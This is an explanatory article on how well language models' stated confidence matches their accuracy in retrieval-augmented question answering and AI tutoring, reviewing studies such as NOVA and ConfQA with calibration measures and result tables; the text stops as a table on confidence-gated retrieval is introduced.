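# Relying on a model's stated confidence in retrieval-augmented question answering and AI tutoring

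## What a model's stated confidence is and how it is tested

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Its stated confidence is the percentage, label such as "high", or phrase such as "I'm fairly certain" that it produces when asked how sure it is of the answer. People use stated confidence to decide whether to check an answer, and software can use it to decide whether to release the answer, search again or pass the question to a person.

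A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

### From question to answer

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program, the retriever, goes through a collection of documents and picks out a few passages that seem to bear on the question. The system puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer from them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the whole process as

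$$(a, c) = f(q, R(q, D))$$

where $q$ is the question, $D$ the documents, $R$ the retriever, which returns a fixed number of passages, and $f$ the model, which gives back an answer $a$ and a stated confidence $c$. In their experiments the documents are Wikipedia articles and the retriever returns three passages. The answer and the confidence come out of the same model after it has processed the same passages. No separate part of the system checks either, so one bad passage can spoil both.

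Some newer systems leave the searching to the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of documents and ordinary tools for searching and reading files, with no fixed retriever. A stated confidence then has to account for more possible errors, since the model may have missed the right file, misread it, or combined two facts wrongly. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which of these happened.

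An AI tutor is a system built on a language model that explains, gives hints or comments on a learner's work. It may well search a textbook or course notes in the way just described. Learners usually ask because they do not know the subject, so they have little to check the answer against. Chhikara mentions tutoring, along with medical diagnosis, as a use in which overconfident errors can mislead, but the paper's experiments used short factual questions. Marking answers right or wrong is not enough to assess a tutor's hints, which can be true and still useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call the measurement of confidence in open-ended text an unsolved problem, so applying figures from quiz questions to a tutor's explanations is an inference.

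### Three things called confidence

A model's stated confidence is text that it generates in the same way as the rest of its answer, whether as a number such as "80%" or a label such as "high". Researchers have to convert a label into a number before they can score it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven labels evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, which puts "high" at 0.83. This value is a scoring convention, and a reader may take "high" to mean something else.

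At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The resulting score also depends on the text before the answer, which is a reason not to treat it as what the model really believes and the stated confidence as a poor report of that belief. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

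The third kind of confidence is the certainty that a reader infers from the prose. An answer without any number can still sound sure, because fluent text contains no hesitation unless the model writes some in. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who report no new experiment, cite studies suggesting that people act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. Users normally see only the text, so they can use the first and third kinds of confidence but not the second.

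### Calibration and separation

A model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the share of its answers that are correct equals that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so a test needs a batch of answers, the model's stated confidence in each, and a judgement of whether each is correct.

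The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence, commonly ten groups each ten points wide, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Zero is perfect.

ECE does not tell a user which answers to distrust. For that the confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often it is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that you win. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives the formula with ties counted as half a win:

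$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

An invented example shows how far the two can part. A model gives ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, and six are right in each group. The first group is off by 0.3 and the second by nothing, so

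$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, treat an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, and by that yardstick 0.15 looks moderate. Now take the pairs. Twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 pairs. In 24 of them the right answer has the higher confidence, in 24 the wrong one has, and 48 are ties. That gives (24 + 24)/96, or 0.5. An answer at 90% is no likelier to be right than one at 60%, and a user who checks only the 60% answers is wasting the effort. (Without the half credit for ties the result would be 0.25, which would wrongly suggest a ranking worse than chance.)

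A model could even reach an ECE of zero in this example by giving every answer 60%, its overall accuracy. Its AUROC would stay at 0.5, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out for any constant confidence. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help rank problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, and give each a probability of success. The probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it settled than for those it did not. A mathematician could use them to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

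Some researchers also report the Brier score, because ECE depends on how answers are grouped. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five did worse than random guessing.

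Marking mistakes affect all these measures. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the text of an accepted answer. Sánchez used a similar rule, audited it, and found that it mostly erred by marking correct answers wrong when they were written in an unexpected form, such as a date in another format. These errors make a model look more overconfident than it is.

### When an answer is worth acting on

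Suppose that accepting a right answer gains $G$, accepting a wrong one costs $L$, and holding back counts as zero. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it is worth on average

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when $p(G+L) > L$, so the rule is to accept when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 4$, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $G$, and it is 50% when a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains.

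Several papers use the same rule with different scoring scales. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, fix the gain at 1 and call the penalty $\lambda$, which makes the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85 when the threshold is 0.85. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts with a threshold $t$, derives a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, and proposes giving the model both in the test instructions.

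Nobody can look up $p$, so a program has to use the stated confidence instead. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether models' confidence supports good decisions. Taken at face value, the ten answers at 90% in the example above are worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points each, or 5 in total, and all of them clear the 80% threshold. But six are right and four are wrong, so the program scores 6 − 16 = −10, which is worse than staying silent. For a learner, the points could be minutes. If she saves one minute by not checking a correct answer and needs four to unlearn a mistake, accepting all ten answers unchecked leaves her ten minutes worse off than checking them all.

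The loss on each wrongly accepted answer is $(G+L)(t-p)$, here 5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1 point. Wang and colleagues use the same expression with the stated confidence in place of $p$, so their version measures whether a model's decisions are consistent with its stated confidence, not how much the user loses.

Under this rule, overconfidence therefore does harm only if the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true probability of being right. An answer that is 85% likely to be right is worth accepting at a threshold of 80%, whether the model states 85% or 98%. A large average gap between confidence and accuracy can therefore do little harm, or it can hide a loss in one part of the work. Both happen in Sánchez's test, in which each model answered 41 questions on invented finance and insurance documents three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol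 gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, 98.5 on average, and got 83% right. The table splits those answers by the number of linked look-ups the question was designed to need, and scores them with $G = 1$ and $L = 4$.

| Look-ups | Answers | Right | Points if the program accepts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 | +24 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | +17 |
| 4 | 51 | 39 | −9 |
| 5 | 21 | 14 | −14 |

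Accepting every answer yields 18 points. Accepting only the answers that needed two or three look-ups would yield 41, but an 80% threshold on stated confidence cannot separate them from the rest, because every answer meets it. The last row covers only seven questions, and the true losses may be smaller because of the marking errors.

### Why the number tends to be too high, and what discounting is

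Models are often overconfident, but not always. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard academic questions, lists calibration errors from 20 to 89 points. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large gaps more weight than ECE does.) The organisers kept questions that had stumped several leading models, which partly accounts for the low accuracy, and everyday questions may not produce gaps that large. Calibration also depends on the model and the task. On the same documents that GPT-5.6 Sol answered with a confidence of 98.5, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Its answers with a stated confidence of 90 or above averaged 94.5 and were right 95% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points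 when it was detecting such portraits. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types. Underconfidence is also a problem, because a user who relies on the stated confidence will discard good answers.

The general tendency comes partly from how developers train chat models. After pre-training a model on raw text, they train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This later stage raises accuracy but harms calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed in six open models. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

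Discounting means replacing a stated confidence with the lower value that past accuracy supports. If a system's 90% answers have been right only 60% of the time, a person can treat the next "90%" as 60%, and software can make the same correction before showing the number. Wu and colleagues made this correction with isotonic regression, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to learn how accuracy rises with stated confidence, and never maps a higher stated confidence to a lower corrected one. The same method reduced the ECE of a retrieval-based research assistant from 0.325 to 0.164, according to *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025).

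A correction of this kind can make two different confidences equal, but it cannot raise a right answer above a wrong one that started with higher confidence. In the invented example, discounting brings all twenty answers to 60%. The program with the 80% threshold then accepts none of them and avoids the loss of 10 points, but it still cannot separate the twelve right answers from the eight wrong ones.

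## A question-answering system given misleading passages

When a retriever returns a passage that is false, out of date or irrelevant, the model's stated confidence should fall. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does. Their study first appeared in January 2026 under the name NAACL, and they later renamed it NOVA.

The passages fall into four kinds. A gold passage supports the correct answer, and a counterfactual passage supports a wrong one. A relevant passage is on the topic but does not contain enough to answer the question, and an irrelevant passage is unrelated to it. Suppose the question is who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A gold passage would name Michio Sugeno, and a counterfactual one might name Geoffrey Hinton. A history of the award that leaves out the 2010 winner would be relevant, and an article on volcanoes would be irrelevant.

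### Calibration with ordinary search results

Liu and colleagues first gave models whatever passages a retriever found. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek made the other two by training Llama and Qwen on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. The study used two retrievers, BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and Contriever, a neural network that ranks them by similarity of meaning. Each question came with three passages in random order, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

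The questions came from four public datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google searches. HotpotQA and Bamboogle questions require combining two facts, and StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps. The table gives the ECE with BM25 first, then with Contriever.

| Model | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | NQ | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 / 0.167 | 0.496 / 0.585 | 0.369 / 0.347 | 0.566 / 0.592 | 0.409 / 0.423 |
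| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 / 0.197 | 0.439 / 0.532 | 0.473 / 0.566 | 0.650 / 0.663 | 0.438 / 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.219 / 0.229 | 0.454 / 0.508 | 0.487 / 0.488 | 0.630 / 0.591 | 0.448 / 0.454 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.266 / 0.270 | 0.587 / 0.678 | 0.602 / 0.623 | 0.753 / 0.760 | 0.552 / 0.583 |

Every model's average exceeds 0.4 with either retriever, well above the 0.25 that counts as unsatisfactory. The figure for StrategyQA is much lower, about 0.2, possibly because its questions are yes-or-no. A model that guesses on such questions is right about half the time, so if it states 90% confidence, it is off by about 40 points. On open questions guesses are almost never right, so the same stated confidence is off by nearly 90 points.

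On StrategyQA, the confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.485 to 0.620. On NQ, AUROC ranged from 0.649 to 0.754. A user deciding which answers to check would therefore get more help from the confidence on NQ, although the average ECE there is more than twice as high.

These results do not show that the passages caused the overconfidence, because they include no run without passages. They also do not show how often the retriever found the answer. A second experiment controlled what the models received.

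### Adding two bad passages to a good one

Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write counterfactual, relevant and irrelevant passages for each question. A model then received the gold passage, which contains the correct answer, either alone or with two generated passages of the same kind. The results cover Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's version of it, on NQ and Bamboogle.

Counterfactual passages did the most damage, raising ECE by an average of 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, and lowering AUROC by 9.1% and 16.1%, respectively. The paper reports both absolute and relative changes as percentages and does not specify which these are. Average stated confidence stayed about the same, so ECE probably rose because accuracy fell.

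Suppose the gold passage dates an event to 1989 and the other two passages date it to 1991. A model that cannot tell which date is right should state a confidence of about 50% at most. If it answers 1989 half the time but states 90% every time, it is overconfident by 40 points, and the user sees the same 90% that the model stated when given only the gold passage.

Relevant and irrelevant passages both raised the average confidence, although they added nothing that could help answer the question. AUROC fell by 4.6% and 10.7% with relevant passages and by 8.6% and 15.7% with irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become more certain simply because they have more text. If so, retrieving extra passages as a precaution may raise a system's stated confidence without improving its answers.

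Wholly irrelevant passages are the least realistic part of the test, because a retriever ranks passages by similarity and seldom returns irrelevant ones unless the collection contains nothing better. Passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer are a more common failure. When a student asks an AI tutor about an exception to a rule, the retriever may well return the textbook page on the rule itself. The test used short factual questions, so we can only infer whether the tutor's confidence would then rise.

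A similar problem appears in systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as links between items, such as a film and its director. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary systems of this kind were severely overconfident even when the retrieved facts were incomplete or unreliable. In the paper's remedy, the model answers the question twice more, once assuming that the retrieved facts were poor and once assuming that it misused them. The confidence then depends on how much the three answers agree.

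### The NOVA rules and the training

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model ought to behave. Let $P$ be the passages and $f$ the model, which returns an answer and a confidence. If $P$ contains a counterfactual passage, the result should be about the same as it would be without any passages:

$$f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$$

They call this Conflict Independence. The same equation applies when $P$ contains no gold passage, under the name Parametric Fallback, after the "parametric" knowledge that a model retains from training. The remaining rule, Noise Invariance, requires that irrelevant passages $P_{\text{irr}}$ make no difference:

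$$f(q, P) \approx f(q, P \setminus P_{\text{irr}})$$

To train models on these rules, the researchers took HotpotQA questions and assembled a group of passages for each. Some groups combined the gold passage with a contradictory one, some combined it with useless ones, and some had no gold passage. Each model wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and whether the group pointed to one answer, then gave its answer and confidence.

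The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. They then chose the remaining response whose confidence was closest to the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong answer as 0%. Balancing the types of group left about 2,000 examples, and the researchers trained each model further on its own selected responses. At test time, the models received no labels showing which passages were good.

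The table compares this training with simpler methods on generated passages. The figures are averages over the four models and four datasets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Plain prompt with the rules added | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA training | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Adding the rules to the prompt achieved about half of the reduction in ECE, but the confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly less well. Training on answers and confidences alone did not reduce ECE on average. Having the model judge the passages before it states a confidence therefore seems to matter, although Liu and colleagues caution that this may not be the only cause of the gain.

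The improvement held up when the models received five passages instead of three. ECE on NQ and Bamboogle fell from 0.277 with the plain prompt to 0.198 after training. The paper calls this test out-of-distribution, but going from three passages to five is a small change. A harder test replaced the generated passages with ones retrieved by Contriever, and average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Despite this large gain, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 30 points on average, so a user would have to discount it even after the training.

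### When a model should not fall back on its memory

The rule for conflicting passages is needed because a model often cannot tell which of two contradictory passages is true. Its memory can help with facts that appear many times in its training text, as facts from Wikipedia often do, but not when the documents are newer than that text or about more local matters.

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor when an essay is due. The tutor searches the course documents and retrieves last year's syllabus, which gives week 6, and this year's, which gives week 8. The model saw neither in training, so without them it can only guess or decline. It would do better to compare their dates and answer week 8, or to tell the student that the syllabuses disagree. Even in NOVA's training examples, every conflicting group includes the gold passage, so a model following the rule sets aside a passage that contains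 the right answer.

Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a way to avoid overconfidence when the evidence is unreliable, even if the answer stays wrong. But the rule lowers confidence only if the model is less confident without passages, which it may not be. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on NQ. It answered 15.5% of the questions correctly from memory. On questions it got wrong both from memory and with search, its answers from memory averaged 88% confidence. With a model like this, the rule would still produce overconfident answers.

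Models can also give wrong answers because they stick to what they remember. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took wrong answers that models had given from memory, put them back into the conversation, and varied the evidence the models received. When the user insisted on the old answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The test used only questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, so it does not show how often memory is more reliable than the evidence. These figures measure accuracy, not stated confidence.

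A safer rule would have the model lower its confidence whenever passages conflict, but answer from memory only if the fact is old and widely documented. Otherwise, the model should report the conflict.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

Other studies found large benefits from retrieval. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed their confidence labels, which range from "low" to "very high", and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 48.7% correctly without web search and 89.3% with it. Three people without climate expertise restored 36.2% correctly.

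Extra reasoning did not make up for a lack of search. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.0% with a modest amount of reasoning and 35.7% with more, but 88.3% with search.

The task was to say how confident the experts were, which is different from stating a confidence that matches one's own accuracy. A model could restore every label and still give a poor estimate of how many it had restored. The reports are public and print the label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so a search may have found it. Lacombe and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Their result shows that search can supply missing information, but it is little evidence of whether a user can rely on the model's stated confidence.

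Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. They gave models of about seven billion parameters short factual questions with ten or twenty passages, and varied how many passages supported the answer. Their measures of confidence included stated confidence and the agreement among 16 answers to the same question. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for these two measures. Llama answered the English questions and Qwen the Chinese ones.

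| Passages | Agreement, English | Agreement, Chinese | Stated, English | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.477 |
| 10 useless | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.139 | 0.441 |
| 1 supporting, 9 useless | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| 1 supporting, 19 useless | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.124 |

When agreement was the measure, a single supporting passage made a large difference, but doubling the number of passages around it had almost no effect. Stated confidence followed the same pattern on the Chinese questions, but on the English ones it scored better with ten useless passages than with one supporting passage and nine useless ones. The scores exclude questions the models refused to answer, which may make the score with only useless passages too high, because the models refused more often in that condition.

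Those refusals were often mistaken. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer from memory. With ten useless passages, it refused 35.5% of them, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 41% to 17%. When one of the ten was a supporting passage, it again refused none.

One way to train a model to refuse is to teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly. When all the passages were useless, the model then refused 68% of answerable questions, an increase over the original model. Another method put useless passages into the training examples and lowered the share to 27%. Better refusals did not reliably improve calibration, and every version that Zhou and colleagues trained was less accurate than the original model when a supporting passage was present.

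The third study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), gave nine models 2,206 four-option medical exam questions. It added either an explanation that supported the correct answer or three explanations taken from unrelated questions. It measured confidence as the probability that a model assigns to the option it chooses, so applying the results to stated confidence is an inference.

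The next table gives accuracy first and average confidence second, both in per cent, for four of the models when the passages came after the question. The confidence averages combine the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers.

| Model | No passage | Supporting passage | Three unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 52 / 57 | 88 / 96 | 39 / 83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49 / 61 | 89 / 82 | 41 / 58 |
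| Qwen2.5-72B | 60 / 63 | 93 / 84 | 45 / 64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38 / 40 | 76 / 52 | 28 / 39 |

Accuracy changed much more than confidence in the two Qwen models and Llama 2, so a supporting passage left them underconfident and unrelated passages left them overconfident. As in the NOVA experiment, unrelated passages raised Phi-3.5's confidence, from 57% to 83%, while its accuracy fell. A supporting passage lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 59% to 21%, which is worse than guessing, so the model may have failed to handle the format of the prompt.

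Given these figures, applying the same discount to Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence in every answer would make the model even more underconfident when its answer rests on a supporting passage, and leave it overconfident when its answer rests on unrelated ones. A good correction would have to depend on which passages the retriever found.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare a gold passage among bad ones with a gold passage alone, which is the best case. Zhou and colleagues and Ozaki and colleagues also compare results with and without passages. A gold passage among bad ones can be worse than a gold passage alone and still better than no passages.

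Calibration can also improve without any change in confidence. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and retrieval raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Users still can't tell from the stated confidence which 10% of the answers are wrong, because it is the same for all of them.

Retrieval may make the remaining errors harder to spot. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to use a search tool, its accuracy on NQ rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. But on the questions it got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect in mathematics. On one set of problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 89% as accuracy rose from 63% to 77%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake,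 whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the model may take as support.

### Current frontier models

NOVA's models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and size matters for calibration. In tests without retrieval, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score in every family they compared. NOVA's figures may therefore overstate the problem in the best current systems. No published test appears to have repeated NOVA's controlled comparison of good, contradictory and useless passages on a frontier model.

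Two recent papers address related questions. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) measures calibration error for models that search a collection of 100,195 documents, but it compares retrievers and models, not kinds of passage. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether a text was faithful to its source. The judgements of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. This does not show that the newer models were better calibrated, because a model can be consistently sure of a wrong judgement.

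The closest test is by Sánchez, who reran six frontier models on his invented finance and insurance documents, this time with the relevant files among many others. The models could not know these documents from training, so the test is a fair stand-in for course notes or company files. It does not separate contradictory files from useless ones.

Accuracy fell for all six models, least for GPT-5.6 Sol (4.1 points) and most for Gemini 3.1 Pro (17.8 points). Stated confidence hardly changed in the two models reported in the most detail. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4, but only 81% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 93.5 on its answers in that range, and 89% were right, so it went from nearly calibrated to slightly overconfident. Its low confidence was also informative, since only one of its six answers below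 60 was right.

Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share falls to about half under a provisional re-marking that accepts more forms of the correct answer.

Sánchez also limited how long a model could search, and a model that reached the limit had to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 25 of its answers this way and got 11 right. Only five of its 123 answers had a stated confidence below 90, so at least 20 of these 25 must have been at 90 or above, and at most about half of those were right. A user could hardly have told from the stated confidence that the search had ended early.

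## Software that acts on the confidence: choosing, searching again, declining

A program can act on a model's confidence before anyone sees the answer. It can keep the most confident of several answers, search again when the confidence is low, pick the document most likely to lead to a right answer, or decline to answer. Inflated confidence does different harm in each case, and sometimes none. Many of these systems use a score computed from token probabilities or a separately trained predictor instead of stated confidence, often because their designers consider it unreliable.

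### Keeping the most confident answer

A retriever that compares meanings relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Different embedding models find different passages for the same question, and a designer rarely knows in advance which will work best. Confident RAG, a method from *Each to Their Own* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2025), avoids this choice by searching once with each of several embedding models. The language model writes a separate answer from each set of passages. The system then computes each answer's confidence from its token probabilities and returns the answer with the highest confidence.

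The researchers compared five ways of computing the confidence. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of their probabilities and so ranks answers in the same order. Another, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$ at each step:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\left(|V|\, p_{ij}\right)$$

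$n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. If all tokens are equally likely, every $p_{ij}$ equals $1/|V|$ and the score is zero. The score rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

The test used 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For each problem, the retriever supplied a textbook section and three solved problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Confident RAG chose among answers from all four embedding models.

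| Model | No passages | Average single embedding model | Best single embedding model | Confident RAG, average log-probability | Confident RAG, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21.0 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

For Qwen, picking one of the four answers at random would score 80.5%, the average for a single embedding model. Picking by average log-probability scored 78.2%, which is worse than picking at random. Picking by self-certainty scored 84.8%.

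Chen and colleagues measure their gains against the average embedding model. Self-certainty gained 1.8 to 4.0 points over the best model, although a designer would need marked answers to find out which model that is. They do not compare the method with a majority vote among the four answers, so part of the gain may come from having several answers to choose from.

Confident RAG needs a right answer to have higher confidence than the wrong answers to the same question. The confidence levels themselves can be inaccurate. If every answer's confidence is 20 points too high, the program still picks the same answer. A good AUROC does not guarantee that right answers rank above wrong ones within each question, because AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. For example, a model might state 95% for every answer to an easy question and 60% for every answer to a hard one. Its AUROC may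 be high, but when only one of four answers to a hard question is right, the program can't use confidence to identify it because all four are at 60%.

Stated confidence would probably produce many such ties, since a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol may state 90 or more for nearly every answer. Uneven inflation would be worse than ties. If useless passages raise a model's confidence, as in the NOVA experiment, the software could choose an answer written from them over a correct answer written from good passages.

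### Searching only when the model is unsure

Searching takes time, and a model can often answer correctly without it. *ConfQA* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a system that searches only when necessary. The researchers first tested whether stated confidence could be used to decide when to search, by asking six models for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. On CRAG, a set of factual questions from five domains, Llama-3.1-70B was right only 33% of the time when it stated 80% confidence. Accuracy mostly rose with stated confidence, so the scores were of some use for ranking answers, but a program that skipped the search at 80% would return about two wrong answers for every right one at that level.

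Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a better calibrated score, but took too much computation. The researchers instead trained Llama to reply "I am unsure" to questions it would otherwise get wrong, and added an instruction to answer only if confident. The model's stated confidence therefore has only two levels, an answer or "I am unsure".

The system first checks whether the question concerns something that changes over time, such as a share price. If so, it answers from search results. Otherwise, it starts a search and sends the question to the model at the same time. If the model answers, the system cancels the search and returns that answer. If the model replies that it is unsure, the system waits for the search and returns an answer based on the retrieved passages.

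The next table compares this with never searching and always searching. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, often about obscure details. The percentages of right and wrong answers do not add up to 100 because the systems left some questions unanswered.

| When the system searches | SimpleQA, right / wrong | SimpleQA, median time | CRAG, right / wrong | CRAG, median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
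| Never | 20.0 / 35.9 | 0.48 s | 58.7 / 25.7 | 0.48 s |
| Always | 78.1 / 10.5 | 1.90 s | 61.1 / 23.8 | 1.90 s |
| When the model is unsure | 77.2 / 11.5 | 1.80 s | 62.3 / 23.5 | 1.28 s |

On CRAG, the median time fell by about 0.6 seconds with no loss of accuracy. (One passage of the paper gives the saving as 0.3 seconds, which does not match the paper's results.) On SimpleQA, the system saved little time because the trained model was unsure about 93% of the questions.

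In the same paper's tests without search, Llama answered 52% of the SimpleQA questions before the training, even when told to answer only if confident, and it answered 35.2% of all the questions incorrectly. If the program had relied on this overconfident model, it would have cancelled the search on those questions, although the system that always searches gets 78% of SimpleQA right. After the training, the model answered only 2.1% of the questions incorrectly without a search.

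*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) uses a program that decides whether to search based on the model's confidence, stated as an ordinary percentage. The model first answers without passages. If it states at least 70% confidence, the program returns the answer. Otherwise, the program supplies a batch of passages and the model answers again, up to three times. If confidence is still below 70% after the third batch, the program declines the question when confidence is 30% or less and passes it on when confidence is higher.

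The study collected all the answers and confidences beforehand and replayed them through the program, once with the stated confidence and once with a discounted one, so any difference came from the discounting. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, the percentage answered at all, and the average number of searches.

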